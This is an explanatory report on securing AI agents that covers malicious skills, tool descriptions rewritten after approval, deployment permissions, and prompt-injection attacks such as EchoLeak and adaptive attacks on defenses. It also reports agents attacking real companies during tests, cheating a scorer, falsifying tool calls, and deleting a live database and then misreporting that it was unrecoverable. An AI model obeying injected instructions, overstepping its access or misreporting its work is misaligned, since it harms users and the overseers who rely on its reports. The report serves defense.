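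The live agent ran the attacker's test command in 97 of the 200 cases, and in 95 of them the cause was its own shell. Reviewers had found no real flaw in 56 of those 97 skills. The researchers then repeated the 97 attacks. When the agent started programs through its usual shell, 92 worked again. When it used a tool that passes each argument to the program as plain data, only 10 worked, and all 10 exploited confirmed flaws in the skills' own code.

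The overall success rate of 48.5% is a poor guide to current agents because it was measured on a small, old model and on skills that the screen had already flagged. In a pilot test, the larger GPT-4o refused input that was recognizably code, but could still pass on values that looked ordinary. The comparison between the two ways of starting a program is more useful because the safer way blocks most of these attacks without relying on the model to recognize them.

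### Dependencies that nobody declared

A skill can also depend on other skills, which bring dependencies of their own. *Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mapped the dependencies of 1.43 million skills from SkillsMP, an index of public skills on GitHub. Of these, 36.6% depended directly on another skill, a software package or an outside service such as a tool server. Only 1.4% had any field for declaring dependencies, so the researchers also searched the instructions and scripts for evidence of them.

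One skill, for designing web pages in the style of Windows 95, lists no packages and only three other skills as dependencies, but those three skills bring in 1,754 packages. Across the whole collection, other skills were the source of 72% of dependencies on packages from npm, the main JavaScript registry, and 73% of those from PyPI, the Python equivalent. A reviewer who reads only the skill the company plans to install will miss these packages.

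Inheritance also keeps known threats in circulation. Jia and colleagues found copies of clawhub1, a malicious skill from the ClawHavoc campaign, in an unrelated GitHub repository. Any skill in that repository that depends on the same collection can load it. Another skill still referred to postmark-mcp, a malicious tool server that collected users' emails. Removing a component from one registry does not remove copies of it or references to it elsewhere.

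### Tool servers that change their descriptions

A user typically approves a tool server once, when connecting it to an agent, but the server's owner can rewrite its tool descriptions later. This concern dates to Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 1, 2025), which called such a change a "rug pull".

Invariant Labs first tested tool descriptions that were malicious from the start. It connected the coding agent Cursor to a tool that supposedly added two numbers. The tool's description contained hidden instructions to read private files and pass their contents to the tool. Cursor sent the attacker a settings file and a private login key. It did ask the user to confirm the call, but the confirmation box didn't show the full input.

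In another experiment, the description of a number-adding tool contained a false rule about a trusted email tool on a different server. Cursor then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient. The attack could work without the agent calling the malicious tool, because the agent had already read its description.

The same month, researchers at Invariant Labs demonstrated in Cursor how a server can change a tool's description after approval. According to PolicyLayer, a security vendor, the server first offered a harmless tool for daily facts. On its second launch, it sent a new description that made the agent forward the user's WhatsApp messages to the attacker through a legitimate WhatsApp server.

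Invariant Labs recommended that clients store a hash of each approved tool description, a short code that changes if the text changes. On April 11, Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) presented a scanner for poisoned and changed descriptions. A year later, Mello's *MCP rug-pull attack worries mount* (2026) quoted the security researcher Nasser Ali Alzahrani as saying that the protocol still allowed tools to change after approval without notification or new consent.

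The protocol's makers have since worked mainly on other problems. Model Context Protocol (2026) presents statelessness as the main change in the July 2026 version, so a server no longer has to keep track of a session. The Agentic AI Foundation also lists stronger authorization for servers reached over the web and a standard format for defining tools. These changes can help a client confirm who is connecting and what kind of input a tool accepts, but none of them requires the client to ask for approval again when the wording of a tool's description changes.

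Microsoft (2026) describes the same weakness in agents built with its Copilot Studio. A change to an approved tool's description leads the agent to query a company database with an analyst's permissions and send data to a server the company has already allowed. Each action looks legitimate, and under default settings there may be no alert. Microsoft matches its existing security controls to each stage of the attack, so the customer still has to turn on and configure the right ones.

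### What each defense covers

Many proposed defenses for agents have little direct evidence behind them. Truong-Le and colleagues identified 660 cases in which a source linked a safeguard to a particular attack, but only 278 included a direct assessment. Five standard supply-chain defenses still have clear uses, though each leaves a different gap.

A digital signature shows who released a component and whether anyone has changed it since. It can also help a buyer tell apart components with similar names, if the buyer knows who the genuine publisher is. This matters for skills, because Jia and colleagues found that 59% shared a name with at least one other skill, nearly always with different content. But a malicious publisher can sign its own work, and an honest publisher's signature doesn't rule out flaws. A signature on the compromised Amazon Q release would have been valid, since AWS published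 that release itself.

Version pinning makes the agent install exactly the version that the buyer reviewed. It would protect against a later malicious update, such as the one attackers made to axios, a JavaScript package. Jia and colleagues found 3,413 skills that depended on axios, 98% of them only through other components. They traced the problem to install instructions that named no version, so a user would get whichever version was available at the time.

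Pinning also preserves old flaws, as the outdated packages on ClawHub show. Li and colleagues cite one study that found pinning alone does not prevent supply-chain attacks and another that found leaving versions open reduces outdated and vulnerable dependencies. A buyer who pins versions therefore needs a regular process for reviewing and adopting updates.

A client can pin a tool server's tool descriptions by hash and block a tool until someone reviews any change to its description. This prevents the rug pull that Invariant Labs demonstrated. It doesn't protect against a description that was malicious when the user approved it, or a remote server whose code changes while the description stays the same. Pinning would also have missed money-radar's changing recommendations, because the skill downloaded them from a website and its own files could stay the same.

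A bill of materials lists a product's components and versions. It lets a company find every affected agent quickly when someone reports a malicious package, but existing tools miss much of what a skill uses. Jia and colleagues tested five of these tools on 500 skills, scoring each from 0 to 1 on how completely and accurately it found dependencies. The five tools scored between 0.18 and 0.25, while the team's own analyzer scored 0.95. The comparison favors the new analyzer because the established tools were not designed to detect other skills or outside services. Even on software packages alone, the best established tool scored only 0.58, against 0.93 for the new analyzer.

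A complete list would still not show whether a component's instructions are safe. It also leaves out what an outside service depends on. Jia and colleagues' analyzer records that a skill uses a tool server but does not list that server's dependencies, and a buyer usually can't find them out either.

Registry review can remove known malware before anyone installs it. After the early ClawHub campaigns, the registry added scans by the antivirus service VirusTotal and by its own ClawScan. Between February and May 2026, Unit 42 still found five harmful skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two used the same fake-prerequisite method as ClawHavoc, three months after its disclosure. Another added 22 megabytes of padding to a file, enough to exceed the size limits of many scanners. The remaining two were money-radar and a skill that drew agents into a cryptocurrency scheme. OpenClaw deleted all five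 after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 does not report how many skills the scans blocked, so these five cases give little indication of how often the review fails.

Automated review doesn't yet replace human reviewers, though better tools will probably help. When Li and colleagues had a language model judge flagged code by reading whole functions, it found 64% of the real flaws, and a third of its warnings were wrong. The manual review of a single registry, which by then had grown far beyond the size Koi first audited, took about two person-months.

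Sandboxed installation means installing a component in an isolated environment that holds no credentials or valuable files. This limits the damage from scripts that run during installation, including the kind that overwrote Claude Code's memory files in the MemoryTrap demonstration. It would not have contained the command that Mac users were given in ClawHavoc, because they were told to paste it into their own terminal, outside any sandbox around the agent. The ClawHub skills with hidden backdoors would also have installed normally, because their malicious code ran only during use. To contain such code, the isolation must continue while the agent works.

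None of these five defenses fixes the weakness in the agent's own shell, which caused most of the successful attacks in the live test by Li and colleagues. Even if a company signs, pins, lists, reviews and sandboxes a flawless travel skill, a hostile email could still trigger a command when the agent starts the skill. Before installing any skill, the company should therefore check whether its agent software starts programs through a shell and, if it does, ask the supplier for a safer method.

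## Deployment: permissions, credentials and isolation

How a company installs an agent largely determines how much harm the agent can do, even when the company has vetted every component. Suppose two companies install the same travel-booking agent. The first runs it under an employee's own account, on a server that can reach the whole internet and the live payroll database, with a payment key that never expires. The second gives it a separate account, a payment key that works for only one booking, and connections to only six approved vendors. If a malicious hotel web page fools both agents, the first could send payroll records to a stranger, while the second could do little more than make a bad booking.

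A model's deployment setup can also affect how it behaves. After agents in its security tests broke into another company in July 2026, OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily a model compromises the systems around it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding program. OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates, and the reduction may be smaller in some cases.

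Seven settings account for most of the difference between installations:

| Setting | Unsafe default | Failure it permits | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent uses an employee's account, or many agents share one | Nobody can tell who acted, and the agent has access it doesn't need | A separate account, linked to the person the agent is working for |
| Credentials | A broad, permanent key that the agent can read | A thief or the agent itself uses the key for something else | A short-lived key for one task, kept outside the agent's environment |
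| Network | Open internet access | The agent leaks data or reaches strangers' systems | No connections except those on a list |
| Production systems | The agent works on live data | One mistake destroys the data | A separate copy, with backups the agent can't touch |
| Approval | A person approves every step, or approves once for everything | The person stops reading, or never sees the harmful step | Approval only for actions that are hard to undo |
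| Safety filters | Off during tests and internal use | Nothing blocks a harmful action | On, or replaced by live monitoring when a test needs them off |
| Logging | Records that nobody reads in time | Harm continues for weeks | Records outside the agent's reach, with alerts and someone who can stop the run |

Software can catch some of these mistakes. For example, Zhang and colleagues' AgentWard system checks an agent's configuration for unsafe defaults and excessive privileges before the agent starts. The incidents below show what unsafe defaults can lead to, but most come from tests at AI companies, so they give little idea of how many ordinary businesses use such defaults.

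### Identity and credentials

An agent that borrows an employee's account can do everything the employee can, and the logs record its actions as the employee's. The company also can't shut out the agent without shutting out the employee. A separate account avoids these problems but can create a confused deputy if the agent may see data that the person asking may not. Access for each task should therefore be the overlap of three sets:

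access = agent's permissions ∩ user's permissions ∩ what the task needs

An employee may be entitled to see their own salary, and the travel agent may be able to book flights, but the agent needs neither form of access to book the employee a train ticket.

In February 2026, the US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, part of NIST, proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists five areas of interest: telling agents apart from people, controlling what each agent may access, linking an agent to the user it acts for, recording actions under the agent's identity, and tracking where its prompts and data came from.

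The standards they list do different jobs. For the travel agent, they could fit together like this:

1. SPIFFE, a framework that gives running programs cryptographic identities, lets other systems verify that a program really is the travel agent.
2. The employee signs in through OpenID Connect, which confirms who they are.
3. OAuth issues a token, a temporary key that lets the agent use the booking service on the employee's behalf.
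4. Next Generation Access Control, a standard for access policies, determines whether this agent may make this booking for this employee.
5. When the company retires the agent, SCIM, a standard for managing accounts across systems, removes its access everywhere.

Booth and colleagues leave the hardest problems as questions for reviewers. They ask how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do, and whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for a single task. They also ask how to decide whether a user may see an answer that an agent assembled from several sources, since the combination may be more sensitive than its parts.

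The paper is a draft proposal, and the planned practice guide would come later. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference talk. NIST has since published a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback continuously.

The project initially covers agents inside an organization and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources. In July 2026, for example, external agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, with the help of credentials that its users had exposed online. A site that receives a valid key can't easily tell whether it came from the key's owner or from a stranger's agent that found it.

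Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one credential for an internal service that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents that were supposed to work separately used this credential to leave one another notes, without exploiting any flaw. They later used it as a starting point for gaining administrator access. Separate credentials would have made it easier to see which agent wrote what and to cut off one agent at a time.

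Short-lived keys mainly protect against theft. They do less to stop an agent from misusing its own key, because an agent can do a lot in an hour. Narrow scope is therefore often more important than early expiry.

### Working on live data

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and recovered it.

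Lemkin had relied on a written instruction to protect the database, but nothing outside the model enforced it. The agent also wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered, and a user who believed it might have given up on recovering it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and announced automatic separation of development and production databases, along with a mode in which the agent can plan without changing anything. No attacker was involved, but separation would have protected the live data whatever the reason for the deletion. The weakness arose at deployment, when the agent received write access to live data, and the harm occurred at runtime.

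### Internet access that nobody intended

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the models were working in environments from an outside testing company, Irregular, where each had to find a piece of secret text on a fictional target's machine. Anthropic had told the models in the prompt that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the models with internet access.

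- Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. It eventually recognized in all four runs that the system was real, but continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems.
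- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

Anthropic found these cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. The two victims Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed anything. A later review found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that the first had missed.

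Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, that it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside testers to block internet access by default, keep access keys outside the environment, and verify the configuration before every evaluation. A live monitor must end any run that goes out of scope.

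Anthropic also now wants testers to write "You should not access the internet" in their prompts instead of "You do not have internet access". The original claim was false, and it gave the models a reason to treat every real system as part of the exercise. The new instruction still applies if someone has left a connection open.

Meta disclosed a similar breach on August 5. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes it to a configuration error, and Willison (2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed Irregular for mistakenly giving the model internet access. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites unnamed sources who said the model, Muse Spark 1.1, also changed the other company's internal systems. Google later confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May during another Irregular test, according to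 a report quoted by Willison (2026). Each AI company was still responsible for checking its supplier's test environment, just as it would check a supplier's code.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI designed its test environment to keep agents away from the internet and, in most cases, from one another. The agents could reach the internal package service because they sometimes needed to install software. OpenAI had tested the sandbox and assumed that this service would only supply packages.

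Those assumptions proved false. Agents found previously unknown flaws in the package service, used it to reach the internet, and turned it into a message board. Between July 11 and 13, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process datasets, and copied four private code repositories. They were trying to get credit for tasks in ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities.

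Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the attack for the research organizations METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. In their written reasoning, agents acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. OpenAI reports that its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

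The investigators had six days on site and delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught several of its errors but couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The broad account is still credible because OpenAI's own investigation reached similar conclusions about the message board, the cheating and the break-in.

OpenAI had several chances to intervene earlier. In late May, an internal team saw agents messaging each other and using forbidden internet access. On June 27, an alert led responders to the message board, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. The package service failed on July 4 under the agents' activity, and the security team rebuilt it. Testing resumed on July 7, and agents had a new message board the next day.

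OpenAI has since removed the package service from that environment and begun moving risky work into more isolated sandboxes. It also requires monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning (training by reward). It will train future models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible.

### Approval, filters and logs

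At one point in the attack, an agent reasoned that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure and paused. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorization. An approval rule therefore has to specify who can approve an action and require approvals to come through a channel that agents can't write to. It also has to limit how often people are asked for approval, because the developers in Anthropic's study seldom refused a dangerous command.

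OpenAI and Anthropic had both switched off their usual safety filters to measure what the models could do. That is a reasonable way to test capability, but it leaves isolation as the main protection. Anthropic later found that the filters on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents in its first report, and the filters in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. Both companies ran these checks after they knew what had happened, and a new incident may be harder to recognize.

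A model's reasoning can also mislead monitors. Anthropic tested a monitor that reviews a model's reasoning after the event, and it missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's repeated claims to be in a simulation. Comparing the reasoning with network records would give a monitor evidence that doesn't depend on the model's account.

The same applies to logs of what an agent did. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. The falsifications they found were obvious, small experiments, though subtler ones would have been harder to detect. A company should therefore keep records from its network and the services the agent uses, separate from the logs of the agent's actions.

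Records are of little use unless someone acts on them. The first three Anthropic incidents began in April, and a letter from the office of US Rep. Casar criticized the company for taking roughly three months to discover them. The fourth took about seven months to discover. OpenAI now expects responders to its most severe alerts to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

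### Configuration errors or model behavior

Anthropic initially described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's behavior departs from what its developers intend. There is a good case for this view, since the prompt was false, the exercise asked the model to attack something, and the break-ins would probably not have happened if internet access had been blocked. Anthropic still believes the last point, and thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack.

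But the same kind of error led to different behavior in different models, so configuration can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic restarted each model partway through its run with altered evidence. Stronger signs that the target was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when clues suggested that it lacked authorization. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it continued the attack in most of its reruns.

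After this work, Anthropic withdrew its first interpretation and found that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task and that they were reckless about the consequences. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the results are weak evidence of what they would do on the real internet.

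The Hugging Face intrusion is much harder to explain as a configuration error. OpenAI did share a credential too widely and miss warnings, but its agents broke through controls. Some agents that read the same message board refused to take part, so the environment didn't fully determine the behavior. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI concluded alignment failed as much as security did. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That count can't be converted to a rate without the number of runs.

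The evidence supports both explanations. In Anthropic's tests, the configuration let the models reach real companies, and the models used that access to attack them. A company deploying someone else's model should start with configuration because it can change that immediately. But it should not assume that the model will behave well if a setting is wrong.

### The agent as a source of threat

A threat model should list the agent itself as a possible source of harm, alongside outsiders, suppliers and careless employees. A useful entry describes the circumstances, the access available to the agent and the control that should prevent the harm. For example, a travel-booking agent that can't find a fare within budget might use a payment card key left on the server to buy a ticket without approval. The control is to keep the key off the server.

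OpenAI's threat model covered its agents, and its controls already addressed unauthorized outbound traffic and visits to prohibited sites. But OpenAI underestimated how agents could share discoveries and combine weaknesses that looked minor separately. The same could happen in an ordinary company, where agents share email, chat and documents. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, argues that replacing OpenAI's package service with such channels would provide everything needed for a worm, a program that spreads itself from system to system. A diagram of the system should therefore show every service through which one agent can leave text for another.

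### Testing isolation

An agent's isolation is an assumption until someone tests it. Anthropic asks its testing partners to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close human supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox. If the model escapes, it should stop and report it. Partners should also confirm that every task is solvable, because an agent with an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around the rules.

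A company with a travel agent can start with simpler checks, in which an engineer works from inside the agent's environment and tries to open a website that isn't on the approved list, connect to the payroll database and read another employee's files. Each attempt should fail and trigger an alert. The company should repeat the checks regularly, since OpenAI warns that several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks can create gaps. OpenAI now uses its own models to test its isolation continuously.

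Passing such tests doesn't prove that isolation will hold. OpenAI had validated its sandbox, but the agents found unknown flaws. Its technical report therefore recommends several independent controls for each security goal. If two controls each fail against 1% of attacks and the failures are independent, both fail against 0.01%. But if both depend on the same package service or credential, one flaw can defeat them together, and the combined failure rate could be as high as 1%.

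## Runtime: hostile content and changing surroundings

Isolation limits which systems a running agent can reach, but the agent still has to read whatever arrives through its permitted connections. An AI travel agent can't book a hotel without reading hotel pages, vendors' messages and tool results.

### Supplies that the agent picks up as it works

Yang and colleagues describe the pages, files, messages and tools that an agent selects during a task as a dynamic supply chain. Its contents depend on the task, the model's choices and what others have published by then, so the same request can bring in different suppliers on different days.

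This supply chain also forms a loop, because the agent's emails, reviews and code changes become part of what it and other agents read later. Yang and colleagues argue that the loop undermines defenses designed for material that flows only from supplier to user.

They divide attacks on the chain into those that supply data and those that exploit tools:

| Side | Point of attack | What the attacker does |
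|---|---|---|
| Data | Within a session | Hides instructions in text, images or sound, or fills the context with false examples for the model to imitate |
| Data | Across sessions | Plants false material in the agent's memory or in a document collection that it searches |
| Tools | Discovery | Gets the agent to choose the wrong tool |
| Tools | Implementation | Hides hostile code in the chosen tool or in a package it installs |
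| Tools | Invocation | Makes the agent misuse a legitimate tool |

One attack on discovery exploits the model's mistakes. A model writing code sometimes names a package that doesn't exist, and the installation would normally fail. But models tend to invent the same names repeatedly, so an attacker can register a malicious package under a likely name and wait for an agent to install it.

Attacks on invocation are hard to detect because every component can be genuine. For example, the travel agent might use the company's approved payment tool with a valid credential but take the account number from a stranger's email. Signatures and lists of approved tools would not help, since the agent is using the right tool. Truong-Le and colleagues counted 284 distinct attacks on agents. The largest group targeted tools, tool servers and actions, although more papers covered prompt injection.

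### EchoLeak: from an email to a data leak

Microsoft 365 Copilot can use a company's emails and documents to answer employees' questions. In 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a way for an outsider to steal data from a Copilot session by sending an email. The employee did not have to click anything. The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describe an attack that crossed five trust boundaries:

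1. **From a stranger to the mailbox.** The attacker sent an employee an email. Companies have to accept mail from strangers, so this step looked normal.
2. **From the mailbox to the model's context.** Copilot retrieved the email as part of the material for an answer. Microsoft's filter for prompt injection failed to recognize the attacker's instructions.
3. **From private records to the answer.** Copilot followed the instructions, retrieved other data and encoded it in a web address. It had legitimate access to that data.
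4. **From the answer to the display.** Copilot normally removed unsafe links, but the attacker used a link format that this step missed.
5. **From the company to the attacker.** A browser rule blocked requests to unknown domains. However, it allowed a Microsoft Teams service that could fetch other addresses, and this service passed the data to the attacker's server.

Each of the three defenses that failed guarded a single boundary. The system could have recorded that a stranger's email had influenced the answer and refused to load any outside content with that answer. That rule would have worked regardless of the link's format or domain. As in the Claude Cowork attack, the approved domain was a weakness because a trustworthy address can still be used to send data to someone else.

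Microsoft introduced the weakness at design by giving one assistant access to private data, emails from strangers and a way to send data out, but the harm would have occurred at runtime. Microsoft rated the vulnerability's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability in its hosted service and said it knew of no attacks on customers.

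An earlier attack on Copilot also began with an email and collected data from the user's inbox, but the data was sent out only if the user clicked a link. *Trust No AI* (2024) reports that Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024. EchoLeak required no click, so training employees to avoid suspicious links would not have prevented it.

A related attack, ShadowLeak, targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it was connected to Gmail. The agent sent the stolen data from the provider's servers, so logs from the victim's browser and company devices might not have recorded the transfer. A company that uses a hosted agent should find out which outgoing requests the provider records and whether customers can see them.

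### How often attacks succeed

Gray Swan, a security company, ran a public competition in which participants attacked agents with indirect prompt injections. Its partners included the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants made more than 250,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded at least once against each.

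*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. Excluding duplicates, 464 people made 271,588 attempts, and 8,648 of those attempts (about 3.2%) succeeded. Participants could add text at a fixed place in a tool result, file or web page. An attempt succeeded if the agent took a specified harmful action and, in most scenarios, hid it from the user. In one scenario, the agent had to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

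Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants successfully attacked Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The attack success rate was 4.8% for agents that called tools, 3.1% for agents that operated a screen and 2.5% for coding agents.

These rates understate how often the agents took harmful actions, because most attacks also had to stay hidden to count. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the other conditions in roughly half of those cases. The 16% figure is more relevant to a company concerned about damage such as lost files, which can occur even when the attack is noticed.

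The test conditions also favored the attackers, who could see the earlier conversation and knew which action they wanted. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. Most of the models ran without extended reasoning, and all are now old.

The researchers tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others, while attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B never worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who breaks the hardest target can therefore have an attack that works on many easier ones. One participant wrote 63 versions of a template that presented the task as a simulation, and the template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

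### Attacks that adapt to the defense

A defense can stop every known attack and still fail against one designed specifically for it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Most of these defenses had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the new attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the 12.

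Their automated attacks worked in a loop. A program proposed hostile texts, scored the results and used the best ones to write new candidates. The table shows results for the defenses that they tested with a search of this kind:

| Defense | How it works | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks parts of the text with delimiters | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
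| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Use a separate classifier to flag hostile text | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate classifier to flag hostile text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Fixed attacks from AgentDojo had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defenses, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. A buyer who saw only those results would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

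Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and let the search see each detector's confidence score, which a real attacker may not see. They tested the defenses on different benchmarks, so the table does not rank them. All 12 defenses also depend on how a model responds to text, so we can learn little from the results about limits in ordinary code, such as a payment cap.

People were still better attackers than the automated search in 2025. The search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, while the participants in a human competition collectively succeeded in all of them.

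### Results for late-2026 models

By late 2026, attacks from the Gray Swan competition worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested whether stronger attackers could still succeed. They used 100 artificial scenarios, each with a user's task and an unrelated action the attacker wanted. For example, the agent might be booking a tutoring session when the attacker used text in a tool result to try to make it record someone's vital signs.

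The attackers' goals were deliberately harmless, because a model may refuse to delete files when it recognizes the danger but still follow a stranger's instruction to do something innocent. An attack succeeded only if the agent called the attacker's chosen tool with almost exactly the right arguments.

Sixteen attacking agents worked in eight teams, shared notes and could see which attempts had scored best. They had 320 attempts per scenario. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt by the strongest attacker, Gemini 4 Argon:

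| Model under attack | Resisted 150 attempts | Resisted 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon, the newest Gemini model, was much harder to attack than the others, but it still failed in a third of the scenarios. Weaker Gemini models almost never broke it within 150 attempts, so a test using only those attackers would have made it look nearly perfect. A good test result can therefore go out of date when attackers get access to a stronger model, even if the agent hasn't changed.

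The researchers switched off the defenses that Google puts around its Gemini models, so the figures don't describe a finished product. They also ran a smaller test against Gemini 3.6 Flash with those defenses on, using 80 AgentDojo scenarios. A swarm running on GLM-5.3 succeeded in six of them within 25 attempts. The two tests had different goals, attackers and numbers of attempts, so comparing them doesn't show how much protection the defenses added.

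Other 2026 tests give very different rates. In *INFUSE* (2026), a language-model judge counted 19.6% of undefended attack runs as compromised on average, with a higher rate for GPT-5 (26.3%) than for the smaller GPT-5-Nano (8.4%). *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested attacks hidden in documents and found rates of 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 84% to 90% for three small open models. Sonnet 5 almost never obeyed instructions to leak data or override its task, so most of its failures came from other kinds of attack.

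*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports that no handwritten browser attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. However, its final validation had only 16 valid attack runs per model. If those runs were independent, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 17%.

These results don't necessarily conflict, because the researchers used different attacks and counted success differently. A supplier's claim that its agent resists 99% of attacks means little unless the supplier also reports how many attempts were made, how freely the attacker could adapt and which defenses were on.

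### Repeated exposure

A low success rate per attempt can still produce a high risk over time. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and n attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table uses the lowest and highest rates from the Gray Swan competition, along with a rate ten times lower than the lowest:

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
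|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 8.5% | 59% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, an attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 139 attempts. If the model becomes ten times more resistant, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts, which may take little effort if each attempt is an email. Here n is the number of hostile attempts, not the number of all pages and messages the agent reads.

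The assumption of independence is doubtful and can make the result too high or too low. The result is too high when the formula uses an average success rate but the actual rate varies widely between situations. Suppose an attack succeeds 1% of the time in half of an agent's tasks and never in the other half. The average rate is 0.5%, so the formula gives a 99% chance of success after 1,000 attempts on one task. But half of the tasks are immune, so the true chance for a task chosen at random is about 50%.

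Assuming a constant chance of success per attempt can underestimate an adaptive attacker, who learns from failures. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 attempts in 87% of scenarios. At a constant chance per attempt, it would have resisted 320 attempts in about 74%, but the measured figure was 66%. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the same calculation predicts 10%, which matches what Kurakin and colleagues measured.

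The attacker's learning across targets had a larger effect. When the strongest attacker started with no stored strategies, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 150 attempts in 35% of scenarios. That share fell to 5% when the attacker could save each successful strategy and reuse it in later scenarios.

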